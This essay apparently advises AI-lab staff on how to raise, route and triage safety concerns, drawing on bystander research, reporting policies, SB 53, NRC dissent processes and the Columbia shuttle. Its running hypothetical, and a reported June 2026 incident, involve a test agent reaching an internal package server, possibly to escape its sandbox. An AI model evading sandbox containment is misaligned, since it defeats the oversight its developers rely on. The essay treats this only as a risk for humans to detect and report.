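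*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found that people are less willing to raise a problem when they think their peers also know about it. The pattern appeared in all three studies: a survey of 132 employees and 25 managers at a Fortune 500 company, a laboratory experiment with 163 undergraduates, and a scenario experiment with 440 working adults in the US. The experiments were needed because the survey could show only a correlation. People who thought that others had the same information felt less responsible for passing it on, and they were even less likely to speak if those others had a better relationship with the manager.

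*The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from the University of Maryland's business school, reports that the results held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference. A company could therefore remove every reason for fear and still hear nothing about a problem the whole office has discussed.

Game theorists explain this with the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose that *n* people know of a problem. Each of them gains *b* if anyone reports it, and anyone who reports it loses a smaller amount *c*. They all decide at the same time, and each stays silent with probability *q*. Reporting is worth *b* − *c*, while staying silent is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average, because a silent person gains *b* only if at least one of the others reports. In equilibrium the two choices are worth the same, so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance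 that nobody reports is *q*ⁿ.

If the cost of reporting is a tenth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| People who know of the problem | Chance that any one of them reports it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Adding people makes it less likely that anyone reports the problem. Behavioral Scientist notes that the dilemma presumes common knowledge, because each person has to know that the others know. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* provides evidence that people do think this way. It tested the prediction that people hold back when they think others feel compelled to help. Kyle Thomas and his colleagues concluded that the bystander effect has "a major strategic component", The Psychologist reported.

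Online discussion can make this worse. Maryland Smith's *Rumors, Open Secrets and Tesla's Blind Spot* suggests that online rumour mills can hinder reform, because people feel less obliged to come forward when more of their colleagues know. Employees who see a thread about the sandbox with 300 reactions may assume that somebody has already reported the problem.

The threshold model and the bystander effect seem to give opposite advice because they apply to different kinds of doubt. De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, distinguish altruistic cooperation, in which people help others at a cost to themselves, from mutualistic cooperation, in which everyone involved benefits. Reporting the stray request to the package server is closer to altruism. One good report is enough, so everyone may wait for someone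 else to file it. Persuading leaders to delay a launch is closer to mutualistic cooperation and takes coordination, because leaders can easily dismiss one objector but not fifty, so everyone may wait for others to object first.

Naming an owner solves the volunteer's problem. If the thread names the person who will report the stray request, that person can't assume someone else is doing it, and everyone else can see whether they have reported it. Hussain and colleagues did not test this remedy, but it follows from their explanation because it makes only one person responsible. The Institute for Public Relations, in its summary of their research, recommends stressing what is unique about each employee's contribution. In a thread, that means asking the network engineer by name about Tuesday's rule change instead of asking whether anyone has thoughts.

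The person who posts a worry should not automatically become its owner, or staff will learn that raising a doubt means extra work for them. A company can keep a rota of people who take on any safety post that still has no owner at the end of the day. The owner then edits the top of the thread to give their name, say whether they have filed a formal report, and set a time for the next update.

### How leaders can answer in public

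If a leader replies to the engineer privately, everyone else who read the post still sees an alarming log with no explanation. A reply in the forum gives them all the same explanation, so they can discuss it without first working out who heard what.

Staff can also check whether a leader keeps a public promise. If the head of research announces that nobody will run agents in the sandbox until the investigation ends, a tester who sees an agent running there during the investigation will know something is wrong. The tester can object more easily because everyone else has read the same promise.

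If a worry is mistaken, a public answer can correct it for the people who came to share it. Suppose someone posts that an agent may have escaped, but the logging tool had recorded the wrong server name. Unless somebody explains this in the same thread, readers may believe for months that an agent escaped.

A useful first answer can be short:

> Several of you have asked whether a test agent reached the package server on Monday night, which it should not have been able to do. The log shows a request and a reply. We don't yet know whether a changed network rule explains this, whether the log is wrong, or whether the agent was trying to get out of its sandbox. Maya Ortiz is investigating, and I have stopped all runs in that sandbox until she finishes. She will post her findings here by noon on Thursday. I will then tell you whether the launch date stands.

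The answer begins by restating the doubt in terms the engineer would accept. If a leader replies to a question about one server by describing the company's deep commitment to safety, the engineer will reasonably conclude that the leader hasn't understood the question or doesn't want to answer it. The answer then separates what people know from what they don't, names an owner and gives a date.

The leader should post again on Thursday even if Maya hasn't finished, and in that case set a new date. When she has finished, the final answer should include her findings, a link to the evidence and what will change. If the leaders decide to launch despite a remaining risk, they should say who made that decision and why. Some staff will still disagree, but they will know the reasons for the decision and whom to ask about it.

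Leaders also have to be careful not to give their opinion too early. The first replies can start an information cascade, and a reply from the chief executive will carry more weight than most. If the chief executive writes "I'm confident this is nothing" ten minutes after the post, an engineer who has a second odd log may decide not to mention it.

Other employees will learn from how leaders treat the person who spoke. Poulton, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *My manager endorsed my coworkers' voice*, found that people who see a manager endorse a colleague's concern are more likely to speak up but can also feel threatened. If a leader praises one engineer lavishly for catching a problem, colleagues who missed it may take the praise as criticism. Thanking the engineer briefly and crediting everyone who supplied a log should reduce that risk.

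### Why managers prefer a private word

Isaakyan, Sherf and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping It Between Us*, found that managers were less likely to endorse an idea or concern when an employee raised it publicly rather than privately, and traced this to the threat to the manager's image. Subra Tangirala, one of the researchers, explained in Maryland Smith's *Have Something To Say?* (2021) that managers feel they are losing control of the conversation and looking inept in front of everyone.

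The reaction was especially strong when the employee was not close to the manager. Yet those employees may have no way to reach the manager except a public meeting. A tester from another department who notices a flaw in the sandbox, for example, probably has little contact with the head of research. Tangirala warns that managers who dismiss public comments lose this outside perspective.

He also suggests that employees will probably have more success if they raise ideas privately. That is sensible advice for getting a manager to adopt a proposal, but it works less well for a safety doubt, because a manager can sincerely agree in private and then do nothing, and nobody else will know that action was needed. There is also some evidence that employees who habitually speak up in public bring about more change in the long run, even though managers react less favourably at the time.

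An employee can make a public post less threatening without hiding the doubt by asking "Can anyone explain this request?" instead of "Why did the safety team miss this?" The second question invites the manager to defend the team instead of finding out the answer. The employee can also warn the manager with a short message before posting. The message should say that the post will go up in an hour rather than ask for permission, because a manager who is asked may offer to handle the matter quietly.

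The company can also help by choosing who answers. The manager who built the sandbox has the most to lose if it turns out to be broken, so someone else should judge the evidence and write the reply. Senior leaders can make it normal to say "I don't know yet" by saying it themselves. Managers who think they must answer everything immediately will find every public question threatening. Some employees will still be afraid to speak in front of everyone, and they need other protections as well.

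### Google's Bard and Altman's staff meeting

Google employees raised doubts publicly and formally before the company released its chatbot Bard in March 2023. According to Bloomberg's 2023 report *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, one employee called Bard worse than useless in an internal message group that February and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed. In March, members of Google's responsible innovation team submitted a risk evaluation saying that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them.

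Gennai gave Bloomberg a different account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders then decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

It is hard to tell from this who was right about Bard. Google kept working on it after the February note, and a company can reasonably release an imperfect product as an experiment if it limits the harm. But the two accounts give staff very different ideas of what happened to the evaluation. In one, a manager overruled her reviewers, and in the other she passed on a longer list of risks to the people who had to decide. Google could have answered publicly in the same message group, naming the decision-makers, the risks they accepted and the safeguards they were relying on. The thousands of people who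 had read the objection could then have compared those safeguards with what they had seen in their own tests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered a much broader worry in September 2026. In the week that Coxon resigned, he told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could pace its AI development, perhaps together with several other labs, though some might not agree. Bloomberg attributed this account to several people familiar with the meeting, and OpenAI declined to comment. Two people who attended told The New York Times that Altman also hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until widely recognised safety standards existed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, had expressed almost the same hope in a recent post.

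Altman made it much easier for employees to discuss a slowdown by answering in front of the whole company. Anyone who wanted one now knew that the chief executive considered it possible and that their colleagues had heard him say so, so an engineer could raise the subject the next day without sounding like a lone alarmist.

As reported, though, Altman's answer gave staff little to check. The phrase "could potentially" doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, and in neither account does he name a person responsible, a date or a condition that would trigger a slowdown. The people who described the meeting may have left out some of these details. Altman also had a practical reason to be vague about joint action, since two people told The New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause.

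Altman could have been more specific about OpenAI's own work. The company said it had recently slowed parts of model development and paused some internal training over safety concerns. He could have told the meeting which training OpenAI had paused, what safeguards it needed before it restarted and who would make that decision. He could also have promised to report back at the next company-wide meeting, where the same employees could have asked whether OpenAI had put those safeguards in place.

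## Taking a doubt up a formal route

Altman could choose how much to tell the staff meeting, but an engineer with a launch two weeks away may need an answer from someone who has a duty to give one. A formal route provides that person. The duty can be narrower than the engineer expects, though, and not quite the same as finding out whether the sandbox works. At one company the recipient has to find out whether anyone broke a commitment, and at another whether the right people knew enough to decide.

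### OpenAI's policy, step by step

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) divides reports into two kinds. *Misconduct* is conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangers workplace health and safety. An *AI safety concern* is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's models, products or services could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include unsafe model behaviour, weak protection against known misuse, and gaps in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults).

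Safety concerns and misconduct overlap. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its public framework for severe risks, as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of an AI safety policy is misconduct. The engineer can't tell from a log whether the person who changed the firewall rule meant to break a policy. Because OpenAI handles the two categories very differently, the engineer should report the facts and ask for a review under both.

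OpenAI prefers that employees start with ordinary working discussion, which is sensible for safety concerns because a compliance officer probably couldn't interpret a sandbox log alone. It also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions and sound reasons, and debated it meaningfully. If so, in OpenAI's view, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. Managers have to take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly, but a manager who thinks the log is harmless may decide there is no concern to pass on.

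OpenAI employees can escalate a safety concern to the Compliance department at any time, for example if they feel uncomfortable raising it in the usual way or think it needs more attention. They can also use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service that the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance manages the line and can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through it.

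Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier arrangements because the channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. The January 2026 policy puts Compliance in charge of reviewing safety concerns, which may reduce the conflict of interest, but Compliance is still part of the company whose launch the engineer is questioning.

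Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts. They ask whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, the review can end there. If not, Compliance can take the matter to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises those leaders on severe risks, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation.

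| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Who reviews it | Usually an investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with experts in the subject |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No target |
| Update | Within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances | No target; Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over |
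| Possible results | Discipline, or changes to policies and processes | No further step, or referral to senior leaders or the board committee |

OpenAI's policy sets targets of a reply within two days and an update within 30 days only for reports of misconduct, not for safety doubts.

The review works best when a decision maker has missed something. If the head of the launch has never seen the engineer's log, Compliance can show it to them, perhaps the same afternoon. The review works less well when the head of the launch has read the log and dismissed it, because Compliance could find that the right person had enough information and close the matter, even if that person was wrong about the sandbox. An engineer using this route should therefore name the person who will decide and list what that person may not have seen.

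### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

Anthropic's investigators examine whether the company broke a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so an engineer who doesn't suspect a breach can't use that route. OpenAI, by contrast, will review any good-faith concern that a model could do harm. Anthropic promises to document the findings, which OpenAI doesn't promise for a safety concern, but Anthropic doesn't say how many days a "prompt" investigation may take.

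Anthropic wrote its reporting policy for employees and board members, but AIWI reads it as also covering research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. That could matter for a sandbox, because an outside tester may be the only person who reads a particular log closely. People who report anonymously use NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) assessed it. Google's general code of conduct describes channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, and both also apply to its extended workforce. Google gave the institute more details in a survey, including investigation timeframes. But people considering a job there can't compare those timeframes with OpenAI's, and outsiders can't check whether Google meets them.

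### The legal minimum in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires some AI developers to provide an anonymous internal process for reporting serious dangers. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The duty applies to *large frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It covers their employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. An engineer who tests agents probably qualifies, but the network engineer who knows about the firewall rule may not. California's general whistleblower law still applies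 to employees who don't qualify.

A covered employee can use the process on either of two grounds. One is a good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

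- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

One unexplained request to a package server does little to show a risk of 50 deaths. The other ground, a good-faith belief that the company has violated the California frontier AI law created by SB 53, will often be easier to meet. That law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company promises sealed test environments in its framework and the engineer's log suggests that one was open, the engineer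 may have grounds for a report.

The company must then update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing. OpenAI's description of its safety reviews doesn't mention monthly updates, but SB 53 requires them for any report that qualifies under the law.

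The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so a company could launch the model while truthfully reporting in monthly updates that it is still investigating.

### The European deadlines

The EU's whistleblower directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, sets firmer deadlines. It generally requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the person who reported what they have done or plan to do, and why. Each EU member state implements the directive through its own laws, so the details vary by country.

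Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The article took effect on August 2, 2026, under the act's general timetable. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity, among other duties. The directive covers reasonable suspicions about actual or potential breaches, so an employee doesn't need proof.

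It also protects far more people than SB 53, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. OpenAI repeats this list in a short EU appendix to its policy. The appendix applies in member states where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. It names Compliance as the impartial function that oversees reports, and lets people report by telephone or ask for a meeting. It mentions the timeframes required by law but doesn't state them.

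So a network engineer in Dublin could have a stronger claim to a timely answer than one in San Francisco. But the directive concerns breaches of law. If the sandbox is weak but the company is still meeting its legal duties, the Dublin engineer may have no right to feedback, even on a good technical objection.

### A route for technical disagreement

Two competent engineers can disagree about what a log means while both act properly, so asking whether either of them broke a rule won't settle the disagreement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a formal route for such cases. Its *differing professional opinion* process lets employees and contractors challenge the agency's established technical, legal or policy positions. A separate *non-concurrence* process covers positions still in draft.

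In the directive that governs the process, the NRC (2023) requires a written submission. The submitter summarises the agency's position, says where it is written down, and explains what is wrong with it. They propose alternatives and describe the consequences if the agency keeps its position. They rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low. Normally they must have tried informal discussion first, and they list whom they spoke to and roughly when.

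The 2023 directive sets these targets, which add up to 135 business days:

| Step | What happens | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme manager checks whether the submission fits the process | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The submitter and the decision-maker try to settle the matter directly | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | The agency appoints reviewers, normally three | 10 |
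| Panel report | The panel investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
| Decision | A senior manager decides and explains why | 30 |

The submitter can nominate panel members, and the panel should normally include one of those nominees. The chair normally comes from an office other than the one handling the case, and can't be the submitter's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the agency excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. Before investigating, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the submitter to agree to it, so that both sides discuss the same problems. The panel should ignore the submitter's qualifications and possible motives.

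The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) concerns a nuclear plant that had problems packaging and shipping radioactive waste. The panel went through a submitter's objections one by one. It couldn't understand why NRC staff had accepted the plant's review of how far the problem extended, and it found the objection on that point substantiated. A short private reply saying that the staff had considered everything would have hidden this gap in their reasoning.

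The panel's recommendations don't bind the senior manager, who normally heads the office that issued the disputed document. But the manager has to explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow it. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves. The agency aims to decide an appeal within another 77 business days. Employees who disagree with the decision must still do any assigned work that follows from it.

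When a case closes, the programme manager posts the file on an internal website, and the agency keeps it for 30 years. Submitters can ask managers to consider making it public, with their names removed if they prefer. An engineer who finds a similar fault ten years later can read what the panel thought of the earlier one.

The process could take 227 business days, or more than ten months, for a case that was appealed, even if it met every target. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes objections by NRC staff after an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The plant's licence let the reactor run for up to ten days without that generator, and the owner got permission to extend this to 21 days and then to 62. Under the 2023 targets, a decision on such an objection would take about 27 weeks, three times as long as the 62 days.

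The NRC has since tried to speed up the process. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (March 2026) describes a revision under which the agency aims to decide a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days. The agency ranks each issue by safety significance, checks whether it has dealt with the same issue before, and frees the assigned staff from other work. Two pilot cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

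That is encouraging, but both pilots used the non-concurrence process, and two cases are too few to show whether faster panels will still catch subtle mistakes. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said thoroughness would not suffer. He also said many of the disputes were not very significant to safety, and staff use the two processes about ten times a year or fewer. An AI developer would need a lighter version for most doubts but could still copy the agreed summary, the reviewer nominated by the submitter and the written reasons, none of which has to take more than a day.

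### Columbia and the demand for proof

A formal route can also require too much evidence too early. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how badly it had damaged the wing, so they wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

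The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, identified three separate requests for images. One came from the chair of the group that had studied the launch film, another from a manager at a NASA contractor, and a third from Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the team assessing the damage. Rocha emailed his to a manager in the engineering organisation, outside the mission's chain of command.

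On January 22 Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, called off the effort to get images from the military. She had asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for the images, and nobody said they did, but she did not ask the damage assessment team. Its members learned that they would have to show a mandatory requirement and were unsure what would count as one. Rocha wrote an e-mail objecting strongly to the decision but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

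The board concluded that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. NASA would normally expect engineers to show that a flight was safe, but here managers would not seek the images until the damage assessment team proved that the flight was unsafe, and the team needed the images to prove it.

Images might not have revealed the hole, and NASA had no easy way to save the crew. But the board judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had found the damage early enough. Foam had also hit shuttles on earlier flights without destroying them, which helps explain why managers were so calm.

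Rocha's request failed partly because of formality, but also because it went through the wrong channel, so the manager who could approve it didn't know who needed the images or why. A clear formal route might have solved that problem. But if that route had first required the engineers to prove that the wing was broken, which they couldn't do, the request would still have failed.

The evidence a reviewer demands should depend on what the employee is asking for. Suppose that missing a real escape from the sandbox would cost a company 100 times as much as delaying a launch by one day, and that a one-day check would reliably detect an escape. The check is worth making if

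probability of an escape × 100 > 1,

so any probability above 1% is enough. If the engineer asks for a 30-day delay instead, the probability has to be above 30%. In the earlier example of the three weak signs, a single sign put the probability at about 6%. That easily justifies a day's check but not a month's delay, and a reviewer who treats both requests alike will refuse a check that the company should have made.

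Narrow rules about scope can do similar damage. Once an NRC panel and a submitter have agreed on a summary of the issues, the panel can't add an issue without approval from the decision-maker and another senior official. This keeps the review manageable, but in a case built from weak signals, the second log may turn up halfway through, and the reviewers need to be able to look at it.

### A submission that someone can act on

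Suppose the engineer files a report on Wednesday, March 3, and the company plans to launch the model on Tuesday, March 16. If each of the deadlines above applied, the engineer would hear back on these dates:

| Rule or target | Latest reply |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Acknowledgement by March 5, update by April 2 |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No date |
| SB 53 | First monthly update in early April |
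| EU whistleblower directive | Acknowledgement by March 10, feedback by June 10 |
| NRC, 2026 targets | Decision between March 18 and April 1 |

Only the acknowledgements would be sure to arrive before the launch, so the engineer has to put a deadline in the submission and explain the reason for it.

> At 02:14 on Tuesday, March 2, an agent under test requested a file from our internal package server, and the server replied. Agents in this sandbox should not be able to reach that server. I attach the log lines. The network team changed a firewall rule on February 23, which may explain how the request got through but not why the agent made it. A tester on another team has seen the same server name in a separate log. Nobody has compared the two logs, and I have not read the agent's full record of commands. I am almost certain that the request and the reply happened, and I think there is about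 a 10% chance that the agent was looking for a way out. I would raise that to more than 50% if its record shows that it tried several other servers first, and lower it to about 1% if its instructions told it to install a package. Priya Shah will decide on the evening of Friday, March 12, whether to launch, and the case for launching relies on tests from this sandbox. As far as I know, she has not seen the log. Repeating the tests takes five working days, so they must start on Monday to finish before she decides, and we need to know by 6 p.m. on Friday, March 5, whether to repeat them. Please keep the sandbox stopped, and ask someone who did not build it to read the agent's record, compare the two logs and check the firewall rule, which should take about a day. If they cannot rule out an escape by the Friday deadline, please tell Priya in writing and start repeating the tests on Monday. Either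 way, please tell me by the Friday deadline who reviewed this and what they found.

The observation contains only what the log shows, so a reviewer who thinks the engineer is overreacting can still accept it. The engineer lists the facts that would change the estimate under "confidence", so the reviewer can look for those first. The engineer also admits they haven't read the agent's full record. Leaving that out might make the report look stronger, but only until the reviewer asked about it.

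The engineer asks for only a day's work because the evidence is weak. If the engineer had asked the company to cancel the launch, the reviewer could fairly have replied that a 10% suspicion doesn't justify it, and the agent's record might have gone unread. A day's work is much harder to refuse, and Priya could still postpone the launch if the result was bad.

The same page needs small changes for different routes. At OpenAI, the sentence about what Priya hasn't seen answers the question Compliance will ask. At Anthropic, the engineer should add the commitment that the open sandbox may have violated, or use another channel if there is no such commitment. In California, an engineer who believes in good faith that the company has violated its published framework should say so and quote the relevant sentence, because that belief brings the report under SB 53, which requires monthly updates. Claiming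 a catastrophic danger just to qualify would be dishonest and would give the reviewer a reason to doubt the rest of the report.

An engineer who is willing to be named should also send the page straight to Priya. Compliance may need a day or two to find the right expert, and Priya can order the check herself in the meantime.

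## Separating serious doubts from noise and performance

Priya will probably read the engineer's page, because in it the engineer asks her for something by Friday. The same log lines would be easier to miss in a company-wide channel, among everything else staff post that day. Somebody has to find the few posts that matter, and the posts that get the most attention are not reliably the most serious.

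### Why forums fill up

Anyone can post in an open forum without proving anything first. This lets in a tester's stray observation, but also a lot of clutter. Five people who notice the same outage each start a thread, because posting is quicker than searching. A joke gets twenty replies. Someone who lost an argument about test budgets brings it up again whenever anyone mentions testing.

People far from the work also post with great confidence, partly because they don't know what would make a specialist hesitate. A salesperson may be certain that the sandbox leaks, while the engineer who built it knows six ways the log could be misleading and writes a cautious paragraph that few people finish. But a company can't just exclude people outside the team, because one of them may know the missing fact.

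Emoji reactions make this worse. People can react to a joke or an alarming sentence in a second but need perhaps twenty minutes to judge a log, so the count mostly reflects quick judgements. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarises earlier research by William Brady and colleagues, which found that each word combining moral judgement with emotion raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%.

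In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied whether likes and shares change what people post later. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation, and the rest about United Airlines dragging a passenger off a plane. When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, for example from five to ten, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The researchers adjusted for number of followers, how much each person tweeted and several other factors.

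This effect is small, and tweet histories can't show what caused it, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants read 12 tweets from an invented network and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and people learned to choose it more often even if every tweet they had read was neutral. In the second, neutral tweets earned more likes for people who had read a neutral feed, and those people learned to post neutral tweets, which suggests that likes can encourage calm as well as outrage.

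The 2–3% figure is not a reliable estimate for Slack. Participants in the experiments had an incentive to collect likes, so the results are evidence that people can learn what an audience rewards, but they don't measure how much engineers care about it. Twitter's algorithm also affects how many people see a post, whereas a chat channel mostly shows messages in order. Twitter users often argue about politics with strangers, while an engineer who raises a foolish alarm has to keep working with the same colleagues. On the other hand, a reaction at work may come from the person who decides on promotions, which could matter more than likes from strangers. The finding most likely to apply at work is that people copy the tone around them. Participants who had read mostly outraged tweets usually began with outrage, and a new employee will probably learn how to raise a doubt from the first threads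 they read.

### Posts made for show can be right

*Performative posting* means posting mainly to be seen holding a view, not to get a risk examined. For example, an employee might write, "Anyone with a conscience would delay the launch," but give no evidence and ignore a colleague who asks for some.

Colleagues often find indignation irritating. One explanation, from *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, is that people who express indignation also reveal their moral commitments to an audience, which can look like self-promotion. But the essay points out that revealing these commitments helps people find and keep company with others who share their values. At work, this may be how worried colleagues discover one another.

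A poster's motive is weak evidence of whether the post is correct. Someone who raises a concern about a sandbox to look principled may still name the right server. People who want admiration for spotting a danger also have a good reason to look for a real one.

It is also too easy to call a critic "performative", which takes less work than reading the log. Every public critic has an audience, so a manager can accuse any of them of playing to it, and the critic can't prove otherwise. Reviewers of technical disagreements at the US nuclear regulator are supposed to ignore a submitter's possible motives, and people who run a forum can adopt the same rule.

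They can ask the poster which log, test or safeguard the worry is about. Someone who wants the risk examined will usually answer. If the poster doesn't answer and the claim would take ten minutes to check, somebody should check it anyway.

### Sorting 500 posts a month

Suppose staff write 500 posts a month in a forum, and 10 of them raise a serious safety doubt. One person reads all 500 and flags 90% of the serious posts and 5% of the rest. The reader flags 9 serious posts and 24.5 others, so about 27% of the roughly 34 flagged posts are serious.

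This is a good result, even though nearly three quarters of the flagged posts are false alarms. The decision owners read 34 posts a month instead of 500, which takes them about 17 hours in total at half an hour per post. But the reader still misses one serious post a month on average.

The table changes one thing at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Posts passed on | Share that are serious | Serious posts missed |
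|---|---|---|---|
| 500 posts, 10 serious; flags 90% and 5% | About 34 | 27% | 1 |
| Tired reader who flags anything doubtful: 70% and 10% | 56 | 12.5% | 3 |
| Tired reader who waves things through: 60% and 2% | About 16 | 38% | 4 |
| Only 2 serious posts among the 500 | About 27 | 7% | 0.2 |
| 2,000 posts, still 10 serious | About 109 | 8% | 1 |

The tired reader who lets posts pass without flagging them is the most dangerous, because the decision owners will think the sorting has improved. They get half as many posts and a larger share are serious, but they can't see the four serious posts that never reached them. A company that judges its reader by the share of flagged posts that prove serious will reward this mistake.

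If serious posts become rarer, a reader who screens them all as carefully as before can still flag mostly false alarms. Decision owners who find that 93% of flagged posts are false alarms may stop opening them.

Worthless reports can wear out the people who have to review them. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, used to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in a blog post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* that worthless reports "take a serious mental toll to manage".

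Rotating the job every week or two should help. A company can also test readers on old posts whose outcomes it knows, since a random check of unflagged posts would rarely find a serious one that readers missed. In the first row of the table, about 466 unflagged posts include one serious one, so a colleague who rereads 50 of them has an 11% chance of finding it.

### Handing a thread to a decision owner

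The reader needs rules for when a thread has to leave the forum. *Triage* means sorting concerns by seriousness and urgency and assigning each to someone, and the triager should hand over a thread if any of these is true:

- Someone claims that a model, a test or a member of staff has broken a safety rule.
- Someone has a result that another person has reproduced, or could reproduce from the details given.
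- A decision that depends on the answer is due before the thread is likely to settle it.

The triager doesn't have to believe the claim, and the number of reactions doesn't matter. The responders who saw OpenAI's agents using a package server as a stepping stone in June 2026 would probably have met the first condition, even though on-call staff thought the run could continue.

One named person should handle triage at any given time, with a deputy for absences, so that nobody leaves it to someone else. That person should not be in charge of the work under discussion, and the company should keep their name at the top of the channel.

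The triager reads new posts at least once a day, starting with those that mention something still running or a decision due soon. If a post is too vague to assign, the triager asks one specific question and sets a time to look again.

The triager next merges duplicate threads by keeping the earliest one, linking the later ones to it, and copying each new observation across with its date and author. Deleting a duplicate could lose a detail that appears nowhere else. Two posts about the same server may describe separate events, so the triager should ask before merging threads that only share a subject. The triager also notes whether multiple posts draw on the same log or on different ones.

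Duplicate reports can make triage safer. If three people report one problem and the triager has an independent 10% chance of missing each post, the chance of missing all three is 0.1%. The real chance will be much higher, because a triager who misunderstands the first post will probably misunderstand the others.

The triager then sends the decision owner a short note with the question, the evidence, the deadline for an answer and a link to the thread. The triager also posts in the thread to say who now has the problem and when to expect a reply. After the handoff, the matter can follow the company's formal route, if a suitable one exists.

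The decision owner finishes by posting the outcome in the same thread. For the engineer's log, it might read:

> This is the outcome as of March 5. Someone who did not build the sandbox read the agent's full record. The agent had instructions to install a package, and it tried no other server. The firewall change of February 23 let the request through, and we reversed that change today. We do not think the agent was looking for a way out. Four other sandboxes use the same firewall rule, and Maya Ortiz will check them by March 10. If you have a log that does not fit this explanation, please post it here.

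If the details are too sensitive to share with everyone, the owner can still post the decision, the date and the name of a person to ask.

Posts that the triager doesn't hand over also need a stated outcome, but one line is enough, such as "Known display fault, fixed on Monday." Without it, the author can't tell whether anyone read the post and may write a more alarming one next time.

### Templates, separate channels, anonymity and votes

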